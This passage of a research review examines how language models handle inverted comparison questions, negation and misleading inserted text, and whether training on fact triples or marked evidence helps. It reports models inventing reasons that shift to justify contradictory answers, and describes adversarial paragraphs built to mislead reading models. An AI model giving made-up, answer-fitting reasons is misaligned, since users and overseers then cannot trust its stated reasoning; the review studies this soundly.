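| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | n/a |
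| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 0.04% (up to 1,024 tokens); 0.25% (up to 64,000) |
| DeepSeek | 1.23% (V3) | 0.37% (R1) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.37% | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | n/a | 0.14% |

Extended reasoning lowered the rate for both Claude and DeepSeek, but even without it, GPT-4o did as well as DeepSeek R1. Claude's rate of 0.04% is partly due to it declining to answer some questions. With the 1,024-token limit, it gave at least one non-answer to 27.1% of the questions. With the higher limit, that fell to 6.5%, but Claude sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no.

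Some of the contradictions may be due to flawed questions. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the automatic filter and judged about 2% ambiguous. This is far too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% contradiction rate, but it is more than the contradiction rates of most of the better models. Before the researchers improved the filter, these rates had ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. One of the paper's examples is also doubtful, because it compares the areas of Pavlohrad and Mérida, and Mérida's area is 27 square kilometers in the Spanish Wikipedia but 59 in the English one. The differences among the best models may therefore be due more to the questions than to the models.

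### Reasons that change with the question

When a model contradicted itself, its written reasons usually changed to support each answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and it said yes 25 times out of 25. Asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*, it said yes 23 times out of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but its "yes" answers placed *Puratchikkaaran* before that year for the first question and after it for the second.

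Other models kept the same facts but changed their reasoning when the question was reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared latitudes and almost always answered correctly that the Ajay River, in India, is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

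A language model sorted the contradictory pairs by type. Across the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, a median of 52% involved only changed facts and a median of 18% involved only a switched argument. These figures are approximate because the types overlap and the sorting was only moderately reliable.

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often lean toward an answer first and then produce reasons for it. They found some support for this in Llama 3.3 70B, where they could predict about two-thirds of the variation between question types in how often the model would say yes, using its internal activity from before it began to reason.

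They also consider a simpler explanation, that each wording leads the model to recall different facts. Claude evidently had no reliable release date for *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked directly, it either responded that it didn't know or gave dates between 1987 and 2014. But if it had picked a date at random each time, it would not have answered yes to both questions almost every time, so the wording must have influenced the date. This could happen whether the model had already determined its answer or was only recalling a date that seemed to fit the question.

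### When the prompt contains the facts

If a passage gave the dates "1961" and "1974", a model wouldn't have to guess from a film's popularity or invent a date, so a wrong answer would point to a problem with reading or comparing. But a passage also adds cues, such as which film it mentions first. Models also often rely on what they learned in training when a passage contradicts it, according to *Accept or Repair* (2026).

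The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 supply the facts but don't simply reverse a comparison about a fixed passage. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on questions that state both values, such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models made most of their errors when the two quantities were nearly equal. Qwen3-4B-Base tended to do better when asked for the larger quantity than for the smaller, though not in every setting. Because the model didn't have to recall either value, trouble with recall probably isn't the only reason models do worse when asked for the lower value.

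Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, described what two people had spent or done and asked whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. They then added a question or hint containing one of those words. Models' answers usually shifted toward the added word. With "equal" in the prompt, models answered "equal" in up to 94% of the cases where it was wrong, an error they rarely made without the added word. When models wrote out their reasoning, most error rates fell below 30%.

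The drift can also go the other way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" 46% of the time after a neutral question at the end of the prompt, and 58% of the time after an indirect hint containing "less". The hints described the first person and the answer described the second, so "less" for one may have suggested "more" for the other. This mismatch also caused scoring problems when the models had to write their reasoning in a fixed format. They often solved the problem but reported that the first person had spent less, when the expected answer was that the second had spent more.

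*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses real passages to test whether models can tell how two events in a story relate in time. GPT-6-Luna was right on 43.6% of before/after pairs when the earlier event came first in the story and on 28.2% when the later event came first. Gemini's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 21.4%. An analysis that controlled for the distance between the sentences and for the correct answer found no significant effect of narration order. But the order in which the prompt listed the two events determined the correct answer, so controlling for the answer also removed the effect of that listing order.

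In a further comparison, DeepSeek's accuracy depended on the order of events in both the story and the list. It was right 91 to 92% of the time unless both put the later event first, when its accuracy fell to 74%. By this standard, the invented film passage would be an easy test, because the passage and the questions both mention the earlier film first. A harder version would put *Night Ferry* first in both.

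In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewrites a "before" question as an "after" question, or the reverse, and uses the result to help check its original answer.

Negation is a related test, and recent models do badly on it even when given a text to read. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" or a similar expression to questions, as in "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly repeated its answer, which the negation had made wrong. Two of their datasets, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, supply a text, while PopQA is a set of factual questions without one.

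| Model | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | PopQA (no text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9% | 68.4% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.0% | 65.1% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 57.1% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.2% | 67.8% | 56.7% |

Giving a model a text clearly doesn't prevent repetition, but the datasets differ too much to show whether it makes repetition more or less common. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, so being able to answer the original question doesn't prevent repetition either. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that the word "not" affects models' internal activity, even when the effect is too weak to change the answer.

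These rates probably overstate how often the same models would fail an inverted comparison. People rarely ask who is not someone's father-in-law, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. An inverted comparison such as "Which film came out later, A or B?" is an ordinary question that names both candidates.

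## Training on supporting sentences and fact triples

If training on reasoning keeps models from taking shortcuts, it should also help them answer inverted questions and sub-questions. Ho and colleagues tested this most directly in 2023. They trained one model in four ways, with and without supporting sentences and fact triples, and tested each version on the original questions, on passages with extra sentences, and on inverted questions and sub-questions. Training on the reasoning helped a little with the original questions and more with the passages that had extra sentences, but it did not help with the inverted questions or sub-questions.

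### One model with three outputs

The model builds on BigBird, a language model that can read long texts. It first narrows down the supplied paragraphs by finding those that match a title or name in the question, following their Wikipedia links to find more, and ranking the candidates by how likely they are to contain supporting facts.

BigBird then reads the question and the selected paragraphs as one long text. It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that represents it in context. Two name-finding programs mark people, places, dates and so on. The model represents a sentence by the numbers for its first and last pieces. It represents a name the same way, but adds the name's type and the sentence it appears in.

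Three components work from these representations:

- The sentence component decides, for each sentence, whether it is a supporting fact.
- The triple component takes each ordered pair of names and picks the relation between them. On 2Wiki it has 33 options, one of which is "no relation". For the pair *The Glass Harbour* and Marta Lindqvist, it should pick "director". A text with *N* names has *N* × (*N* − 1) such pairs, so ten names require 90 decisions.
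- The answer component decides whether the answer is "yes", "no", a stretch of text or missing. If it is a stretch of text, the component also predicts where it starts and ends.

Training reduces a single joint loss, a weighted sum of the errors on all the outputs:

L = 4 × L(sentences) + 15 × L(triples) + L(answer start) + L(answer end) + L(answer type)

Ho and colleagues chose the weights after a few trial runs. The weight of 15 doesn't necessarily mean that the triples dominated training, since that also depends on how large each error is.

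All three components share BigBird, so learning the triples changes the representations that the answer component uses. But the answer component doesn't receive the triples themselves, so the model can correctly output that *The Glass Harbour* came out in 1961 and *Night Ferry* in 1974 and still base its answer on something else in the text.

### Small gains on the original questions

The four settings were answers only, answers plus supporting sentences, answers plus triples, and all three. Ho and colleagues trained on 167,454 questions from 2Wiki and tested on 12,576. They also used HotpotQA-small, which contains 4,588 HotpotQA questions for which an earlier project, R4C, had collected triples from online workers. They used 3,671 of these for training and the other 917 for testing.

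| Training | 2Wiki EM | 2Wiki F1 | HotpotQA-small EM | HotpotQA-small F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 72.0 | 77.9 | 52.9 | 66.4 |
| Answers and sentences | 72.8 | 78.7 | 54.4 | 69.0 |
| Answers and triples | 72.3 | 78.2 | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| All three | 73.6 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 69.4 |

On 2Wiki, neither kind of supervision made much difference alone, but together they added 1.5 F1 points. The gain on HotpotQA-small was 3.0 F1 points and 1.85 EM points, the latter equal to 17 more correct answers out of 917.

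The model learned 2Wiki's triples fairly well. When trained on all three outputs, it got every triple right for 46.0% of the questions, with an F1 of 76.7. On the 2Wiki test set, its triple F1 was about two points below the human upper bound. On HotpotQA-small, it got every triple right for 6.4% of the questions. The workers had phrased their triples freely, which left 2,526 different relations even after Ho and colleagues merged near-duplicates such as "is in" and "is located in".

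Triples seemed to help more on HotpotQA-small, which is odd because the model mostly got them wrong there. HotpotQA-small has so few training questions that any extra information about which parts of the text matter may have been useful.

### Extra sentences in the passage

Ho and colleagues added one or two sentences to every paragraph in 2Wiki to disrupt the first-sentence shortcut. They left the questions and answers unchanged.

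They made four versions of each test set. One adds a sentence unrelated to the paragraph, chosen at random from a collection of sentences from academic papers. Another adds a bland remark about the paragraph's subject, such as "*The Glass Harbour* is a nice film". The other two add both sentences, one in each order. The table shows the relative drop in EM on 2Wiki, averaged over five random versions of each set.

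| Training | Unrelated sentence | Related sentence | Related, then unrelated | Unrelated, then related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13.4% | 3.5% | 12.3% | 19.0% |
| Answers and sentences | 11.0% | 4.2% | 11.2% | 17.6% |
| Answers and triples | 7.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 8.9% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the triples. The model trained on answers and triples had the smallest drop on all four sets. Training on supporting sentences alone helped only slightly, and it hurt slightly when the added sentence was related.

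The benefit was also almost entirely on comparison questions, where the first-sentence shortcut is strongest. In the first random version of the unrelated-sentence set, the answer-only model fell from 79.0 to 59.5 EM on comparison questions, while the model with triples fell from 78.9 to 67.7. When two sentences were added, with the unrelated one first, the answer-only model scored 51.1 on comparison questions, about what it would get by guessing between two candidates. On bridge questions, adding a single unrelated sentence lowered no model's score by more than about 4%, and the answer-only model's score fell the least.

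On HotpotQA-small there was no clear benefit. The model trained on answers and triples had the largest drop on three of the four sets, perhaps because it had hardly learned the triples. Ho and colleagues also point out that this dataset has fewer comparison questions and a weaker first-sentence pattern. The results are also noisy, as the answer-only model's drop went from 0.2% to 4.8% when they changed only which unrelated sentences they added.

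So training on triples made the model less dependent on one shortcut, at least on 2Wiki. You might expect it to do better on inverted comparisons, since it had evidently become better at finding the two facts to compare.

### Inverted questions and sub-questions

Nobody had made rewritten questions for 2Wiki, so Ho and colleagues adapted two of the rules from *Break, Perturb, Build*. They inverted the comparison questions and replaced the bridge questions with sub-questions, such as "Who is the father of Joan of Valois?" This gave them 12,576 rewritten questions, as many as in the original test set.

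| Training | Original EM | Rewritten EM | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 72.0 | 37.1 | 48.5% |
| Answers and sentences | 72.8 | 34.3 | 53.0% |
| Answers and triples | 72.3 | 32.7 | 54.8% |
| All three | 73.6 | 34.2 | 53.5% |

The answer-only model had the lowest score on the original questions and the highest on the rewritten ones. It got about 555 more rewritten questions right than the model trained on answers and triples. This gap is about seven times the standard error, so the choice of test questions can't explain it.

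The scores combine the two kinds of rewrite. Comparison questions make up 46% of 2Wiki, so if each question produced one variant, a little under half of the variants are inverted questions and the rest are sub-questions. (The paper's check for word-overlap shortcuts lists 5,791 bridge questions in 2Wiki, but that is 46% of the set, so the number is probably the count of comparison questions.) Reasoning supervision could have helped with one kind and hurt with the other, and the averages could look the same as if it had slightly hurt both.

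### The HotpotQA variants

For HotpotQA-small, Ho and colleagues reused the 659 variants that Geva and colleagues had generated from the same original questions. Crowd workers had approved 134 of these. The table shows numbers of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages, and the last column is the difference between the two sets.

| Training | All 659 | Relative drop in EM | Relative drop in F1 | The 134 approved | The other 525 |
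|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 266 (40.4%) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 50 (37.3%) | 216 (41.1%) |
| Answers and sentences | 275 (41.7%) | 23.3% | 23.9% | 46 (34.3%) | 229 (43.6%) |
| Answers and triples | 282 (42.8%) | 21.8% | 24.5% | 37 (27.6%) | 245 (46.7%) |
| All three | 267 (40.5%) | 26.0% | 26.4% | 42 (31.3%) | 225 (42.9%) |

Ho and colleagues write that the answer-only model again had the smallest drop. That is true of F1, but not of EM on the full set, where the model trained on answers and triples had the smallest drop and the answer-only model got the fewest questions right. The four models are within 16 questions of each other, so it would be fairer to call the result a tie.

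The approved questions seem to support the paper's claim more strongly, at 37.3% against 27.6%, but the difference is only 13 questions. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models trained on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones, which would make the gap more convincing, but the published totals don't show how much the errors overlapped.

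On the other 525 questions, the model trained on answers and triples led the answer-only model by 29 questions, or about 1.8 standard errors by the same calculation. This is evidence that triples make a model more robust, and it is nearly as strong as the approved set's evidence that they make it less robust. Some of the 525 must have bad labels, which is a reason to trust the approved set more, but there is no obvious reason why bad labels alone would favor either model. The two groups may also contain different kinds of rewrites.

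These variants are a poor test of inversion. Flipped comparisons make up only about 4% of the full HotpotQA set that Geva and colleagues generated. At that rate, they would account for fewer than 30 of the 659 questions here. Many of the others are yes/no questions containing a number, a kind of rewrite Ho and colleagues did not use for 2Wiki.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that HotpotQA-small is small. They also considered MuSiQue, but only 2,253 of its 19,938 training questions had reasoning steps in the form of triples. 2Wiki is therefore the only large test, and the study's third finding depends almost entirely on it.

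### One training run per setting

A large test set reduces the chance variation that comes from the choice of questions, but not the variation that comes from training. Training the same model on the same data with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the examples) produces a slightly different model. Ho and colleagues fixed the seed so that others could reproduce their results, and they report one trained model for each setting. The five random versions of the extra-sentence sets don't show how much results vary between seeds, because the same four models were tested on all five.

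*CoEM* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much training runs can differ. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to collect evidence from 800 documents, and repeated each setup with three seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 0.85 F1 points on HotpotQA and 2Wiki. If the standard deviation between runs is about 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the 1.5-point gain that Ho and colleagues found on the original 2Wiki questions could easily be due to chance.

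The gap of 4.4 EM points on the rewritten questions is harder to attribute to chance. However, the estimate of chance variation comes from a different model, tested on questions like those it was trained on. Scores on unfamiliar questions may well vary more between runs, since training does nothing to keep them stable. Ho and colleagues say that their scores on the rewritten questions were stable by the final pass through the training data, but this describes stability within one run rather than across several.

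The three models with reasoning supervision scored within 1.6 points of each other on the rewritten questions, and all scored at least 2.8 points below the answer-only model. The study gives good reason to doubt that this kind of supervision makes models much more robust to rewritten questions. It is much weaker evidence that the supervision does harm, because the answer-only model would have come first one time in four if the four models had differed only by luck.

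### Right triples with wrong answers

On the rewritten 2Wiki questions, the model trained on all three outputs got the triples right for 6,450 questions and answered 2,420 of those (37.5%) correctly. Ho and colleagues take this low rate as a sign that the triples have no significant effect on the answer.

We can't conclude that from the 37.5% alone. We also need to know how often the model was right when its triples were wrong, which we can calculate by subtraction from the published totals.

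| Training | Questions with right triples | Of these, answer right | Questions with wrong triples | Of these, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and triples | 6,851 | 2,249 (32.8%) | 5,725 | 1,860 (32.5%) |
| All three | 6,450 | 2,420 (37.5%) | 6,126 | 1,880 (30.7%) |

For the model trained on answers and triples, the two rates are practically the same. It got both the answer and the triples right on 2,249 questions, and we would expect about 2,238 if the two were unrelated. This model was therefore hardly more likely to answer correctly when it found the right triples.

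With all three outputs, the difference is 6.8 points. This could be because the answer component made some use of what the model had learned about triples, or because some passages are easier to read, which would help with both triples and answers.

More surprisingly, the model trained on answers and triples had every triple right for more of the rewritten questions (54.5%) than the original ones (46.1%), even though its answers fell from 72.3 EM to 32.7. The triples probably improved because of the sub-questions, which require only one triple. A simple program that took the answer from the triples, comparing two dates where necessary, could have answered more than half of the rewritten questions correctly, whereas the model's own answer component got less than a third right.

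The paper's examples show how this happens:

- Asked who directed *Polish-Russian War*, the model trained on all three outputs produced the correct triple, with Xawery Żuławski as director. But it answered "Andrzej Żuławski", who is Xawery's father and also a director.
- Asked who Francesca von Habsburg's spouse is, it produced a triple with the right name, Karl von Habsburg, but answered "Princess Regina of Saxe-Meiningen". Regina is Karl's mother.
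- Asked whether two airports are in different countries, it correctly placed one in Canada and the other in the United States, and answered "no".
- Asked which of two films has the director who was born later, it found both directors and both birth dates, and chose the film whose director was born 25 years earlier.

In the last two cases, the model's answer would have been right before the question was inverted. The Habsburg answer may be a similar mistake. Regina is the right answer to a two-step question about Francesca's mother-in-law, and the model had trained on such questions, so it may have taken one step too many. If so, better training on full chains of reasoning could make a model worse at stopping after one step.

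There is one problem with the comparison of rates. Because it pools inverted questions and sub-questions, it could hide a real connection between triples and answers. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model is tested on 100 questions of each kind:

| Question | Right triples: answers right | Wrong triples: answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 20 of 80 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Sub-question | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
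| Both kinds | 32 of 100 (32%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Here, correct triples are associated with better answers for both kinds of question, but the association disappears when the two kinds are combined, because the triples are easiest to find for the questions that are hardest to answer. Something similar could happen on 2Wiki, where the values needed for comparison questions are often in the first sentence. Separate figures for the two kinds of rewrite would show whether it does.

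Even so, the model gave thousands of wrong answers while its own triples were right. It was trained to produce both answers and triples, but nothing in the training required them to agree. An earlier model, CRERC, has separate modules for extracting relations, reading and comparing. It scored about 4.5 EM points lower than the BigBird model on 2Wiki's original test questions. Ho and colleagues tested only their own model on the rewritten questions, because they wanted to study the effect of joint training, so their results don't show how CRERC would do on them.

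### Why the triples didn't help

One of three reasons Ho and colleagues suggest is that their model ignores the order of the triples. It predicts an unordered set of relations, so it never learns that you have to identify the director of *The Glass Harbour* before looking up a birthplace.

Order does seem to matter for answering full multi-step questions. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) found that language models did better on 2Wiki when they could produce only triples that connect into a chain, especially on questions with more than two steps. *TRACE the Evidence* (2024) built chains one triple at a time, using each to help find the next. This method found supporting evidence more reliably than fetching the most relevant triples all at once.

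But order is a weak explanation for the failures on the rewritten questions. A sub-question needs only one triple, and the dates in a simple inverted comparison can be found in any order. Only the more complex comparisons, such as those about the directors of two films, involve a chain. The order in which a model reads the triples may not matter much either. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5, on the same triples with the relevant ones first or shuffled, and found an average F1 difference of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

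Another suggestion is that the triples give the two release dates but not the comparison. This could well explain some of the results on the inverted questions, including the one about the two directors' birth dates. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found a similar weakness in models trained on invented biographies, which had learned the individual facts but had trouble learning to compare two people's attributes unless they wrote the attributes out first. Those models had no passage, but the result supports the idea that a model has to learn comparison separately. The missing comparison can't explain the results on the sub-questions, though, because there the triple contains the whole answer.

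The remaining suggestion, that the two tasks differ in form, applies to both kinds of rewrite. The model produces a triple by taking two names and picking a relation from a list, but to answer a question it has to work out from the wording which name to return. It can learn that "director" connects *Polish-Russian War* and Xawery Żuławski without learning that "Who is the director of *Polish-Russian War*?" asks for that connection. Ho and colleagues recommend that future studies express the reasoning as sub-questions, which would make the two tasks look alike. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) later used answers to sub-questions to create training labels for multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, which raised accuracy for models of three sizes.

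This explanation fits the evidence best, but the model's design matters at least as much as the form of the task. The answer component does not take the triples as input, so its answers need not depend on them, whatever their form.

Models may also make little use of the evidence they do receive. In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave several reading models either only the final passage, which contained the answer, or the full chain of passages leading to it. The extra passages raised F1 by at most 1.3 points. A different way of matching the passages to the question did better, so the models had left useful information unused.

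### When the answer comes after the evidence

No later study seems to have repeated the full experiment with several training runs and separate scores for inverted questions and sub-questions. The closest, *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023), has a different design. It compared two models based on T5, a text-generating model from Google. FiD learned to write only the answer, while Path-FiD learned to write the titles of the relevant paragraphs and the supporting facts first, and then the answer. (For MuSiQue, it wrote the intermediate answers in place of the supporting facts.) Because Path-FiD writes the answer last, the answer can depend on the evidence before it.

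They also tested for what they call disconnected reasoning. The test makes two versions of a HotpotQA question, each with only one of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. A model that still finds the answer can't have combined the paragraphs, so a lower score is better.

| Model | HotpotQA EM | MuSiQue EM | Disconnected reasoning, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, base size | 61.8 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Path-FiD, base size | 62.0 | 34.7 | 45.5 |
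| FiD, large | 65.6 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| Path-FiD, large | 65.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |

Learning to write out the path made no real difference on HotpotQA but added 5 to 6 points on MuSiQue, which its makers designed to be harder to solve by shortcuts. It also reduced disconnected reasoning by about 5 points. Ho and colleagues similarly found on 2Wiki that reasoning supervision weakened a shortcut while barely changing the scores on the original questions. But Ramesh and colleagues did not rewrite any questions, so we don't know whether Path-FiD would do better on questions where "first" is changed to "later".

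A model that writes out its evidence before answering may not use that evidence. One HotpotQA question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964. Path-FiD started from the wrong paragraph, about a sea monster called Chessie, but still correctly answered "Dewey Lake Monster". A third model, which also used the links between paragraphs, wrote the correct path but answered "Bigfoot".

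The study also compared several forms of path on MuSiQue, which bears on the idea that sub-questions would be better supervision than triples. The base model scored 34.7 EM when it wrote paragraph titles and intermediate answers, 33.4 when it also wrote the sub-questions, and 31.6 when it wrote only the sub-questions before the final answer. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the longest path's lower score to the difficulty of generating a long text. The comparison tested writing sub-questions rather than answering them, so it doesn't refute Ho and colleagues' recommendation, but phrasing the steps as questions is evidently not enough to make them useful.

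### Evidence and answers in language models

Current language models can also answer correctly when the text does not support all of their reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) checked individual steps in the written reasoning of language models on four datasets, including 2Wiki. When at least one step was unsupported, the final answer was still correct 49.5% of the time, and 51.6% of the time on the two multi-hop datasets. This happened even though the models, like Path-FiD, wrote their reasoning before the answer and could use it when answering.

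Better evidence doesn't necessarily bring better answers either. In one experiment, Canedo told language models to list their evidence triples before the answer instead of after it. The accuracy of the listed triples rose by 0.028, while answer F1 fell by 0.021. Both changes are small, and they came from changing the prompt, without any training.

Training on evidence has produced clearer gains. In *CoEM*, a reward for keeping the right evidence raised F1 by 4.5 points on HotpotQA and 5.6 on 2Wiki, compared with a version with the same answer weight but no evidence reward. These gains are several times the variation between seeds. *REFACT* (2026) found that training Qwen3 models on answers alone brought limited improvement, while training them on reasoning that cites numbered facts helped more. Removing the numbers made the results worse, so linking each step to its source seems to help in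 itself.

Triples can also leave out useful context. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) trained language models on medical questions built from triples, with or without other triples from the same piece of text. The models trained with the surrounding triples did better on multi-step questions about both diseases in the study. The triples in 2Wiki lack this context because they contain only the facts that the question needs.

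The result that comes closest to contradicting Ho and colleagues is also from medicine. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) rewarded a language model for correct answers and for reasoning that followed the correct path through a network of facts. The model wrote this reasoning on the way to its answer, not as a separate output. After training on questions with one to three steps, the model improved on questions with four and five, and its accuracy held up when the researchers changed the format of the questions. But changing the format leaves the correct answer the same, so this is closer to a paraphrase test than to an inversion.

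## Training models to mark evidence or write out their reasoning

A model can learn to mark the sentences that support its answer, or to explain the answer in ordinary language, instead of producing fact triples. Most tests of marked evidence add misleading text to the passage and leave the question unchanged. Like the attack by Ding and colleagues, they therefore show little about how a model handles inverted questions or sub-questions.

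### Misleading paragraphs in HotpotQA

Jiang and Bansal made their false paragraphs by copying the paragraph that contains the answer and changing a few words. One question asks where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. The true paragraph places the company, Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. The false copy calls the company "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" and places it in Delhi. The copy matches the wording of the question, but a reader who has worked out who employed Warrier can rule it out. The model answered "Mumbai" before the researchers added the copy and "Delhi" afterwards.

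This test changes only the passage. The researchers checked 50 altered examples and found none in which a false paragraph contradicted the correct answer. They did not alter the comparison questions, which make up about 21% of the test set, so the average scores understate how much performance drops on bridge questions.

The table gives EM scores for two models after training on ordinary HotpotQA passages. The one-step model compares the whole question with the text at once. The two-step model concentrates on one part of the question at a time, so for the question about Kasper Schmeichel it should look for his father first and the 1992 vote second.

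| Model | Trained on supporting facts | Original passages | Misleading passages | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | No | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37% |
| One-step | Yes | 43.12 | 34.00 | 21% |
| Two-step | No | 47.68 | 34.71 | 27% |
| Two-step | Yes | 46.41 | 32.30 | 30% |

Training to mark supporting facts made the one-step model much more robust but slightly hurt the two-step model. Jiang and Bansal suggest that the two-step model does better without this extra task because training can then fit it more closely to predicting answers. It also needed supporting facts less, because the researchers had already trained it to find the name that links the two steps, such as Tata Consultancy Services.

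Training the model on the linking name is itself a kind of reasoning supervision. Without it, a slightly different version of the two-step model scored 43.31 on the original passages and 31.80 on the misleading ones, a relative drop of 27%. The training made the model more accurate, but the relative drop was still 27%.

The results changed when the researchers added misleading passages to the training data:

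| Model | Trained on supporting facts | Original passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | No | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-step | Yes | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | No | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step | Yes | 47.08 | 46.87 |

Training to mark supporting facts now helped both models, by 6 to 7 points on the misleading passages, and almost eliminated the drop. This is probably because a model can often use the word-overlap shortcut to find the supporting sentences in an ordinary HotpotQA passage. False copies block that shortcut, so the model has to learn something about the first step to mark the right sentence.

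The same program made the false paragraphs for training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to recognize its output. A false paragraph's title would normally appear nowhere else in the passage, which would reveal that it was false, so the researchers also added a genuine paragraph that mentions the title. When they doubled the number of false paragraphs in the test, the one-step model lost another 3.5 points without supporting facts and 1.2 with them.

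### Selecting sentences before answering

In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, the model could produce the right triples but ignore them when answering. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests a design that makes the answer depend on the evidence. One BERT model, the selector, scores the sentences in the passage and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A second BERT model answers from those sentences alone. If the selector leaves out a misleading sentence, that sentence can't affect the answer.

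The selector can learn from answers alone, because a poor selection tends to produce a wrong answer. It can also learn from evidence that people have marked, which two of the datasets, FEVER and MultiRC, include. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. In this work, the task in MultiRC is to decide whether a proposed answer to a question is right. SQuAD has no marked evidence, so the researchers used the sentence containing the answer as the evidence.

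They did not change the questions or claims, but added one sentence at the beginning or end of the passage. Adding a random string of words or a random Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points. Sentences that imitated the question lowered them much more. When the question was "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", for example, the added sentence placed "the Champ Bowl 40" in Chicago.

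The table shows scores before and after this last kind of attack, averaged over the two positions. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the others.

| Model | Trained on marked evidence | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole passage | No | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Reads the whole passage | Yes | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Selects sentences first | No | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
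| Selects sentences first | Yes | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Without marked evidence, selecting sentences before answering reduced the drop in score under attack on all three datasets. But the selecting model scored clearly higher than the ordinary model under attack only on FEVER. On MultiRC the two scored almost the same. On SQuAD the selecting model scored ten points lower before the attack and was still behind under attack.

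Training the selector on marked evidence made the drop under attack larger on every dataset. Chen and colleagues put the increase at 4 to 10 points, while the scores in the table give 3.2 to 9.4. The drop grew because the model did better on the original passages but lost that advantage once the misleading sentence was added. Its scores under attack hardly changed, so the training made it neither more robust nor much worse at handling misleading text.

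The selector's choices on FEVER suggest why. When the misleading sentence came first in the passage, the selector trained on answers alone kept the right evidence for 66% of the claims and the misleading sentence for 56%. Training with marked evidence raised both figures to 88%. The selector had probably learned to pick sentences that resemble the claim, and the researchers had written the misleading sentences to resemble it.

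Marked evidence shows a selector which sentences to keep but gives it little practice in rejecting plausible but misleading ones. Chen and colleagues therefore inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for keeping them. On FEVER, learning to reject these unrelated sentences also helped the model against sentences designed to mislead it. Its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6 to 87.0 without marked evidence and from 81.4 to 86.1 with it.

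The position of the misleading sentence had a strong effect that the averages don't show. On SQuAD, the score of the selecting model trained on answers alone fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the misleading sentence came last, but to 40.9 when it came first. This looks like the same first-sentence shortcut, this time affecting which evidence the model selects.

Selecting evidence can also make a model more vulnerable to irrelevant text. In a task where models judged what hotel guests thought of the cleanliness, the researchers added sentences such as "My car is dirty" to the reviews. The selector, which picks single words in this task, kept "clean" or "dirty" 98.5% of the time. The selecting model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3%, while the accuracy of the model that read everything fell from 99.5% to 79.3%.

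### Writing a reason after the answer

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models to explain their answers in ordinary language, using reasons that people had written. They used two tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A couple play in the tide with their young son" contradicts "The family is sitting down for dinner", because the family can't do both at once. The other task is answering multiple-choice questions about common sense, without a passage. Neither task is reading comprehension in the usual sense.

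The models wrote the answer before the reason because earlier work had found that this order gave better results after fine-tuning. A model can't change its answer once it starts writing the reason, so any benefit has to come from what the model learned during training, as with the fact triples.

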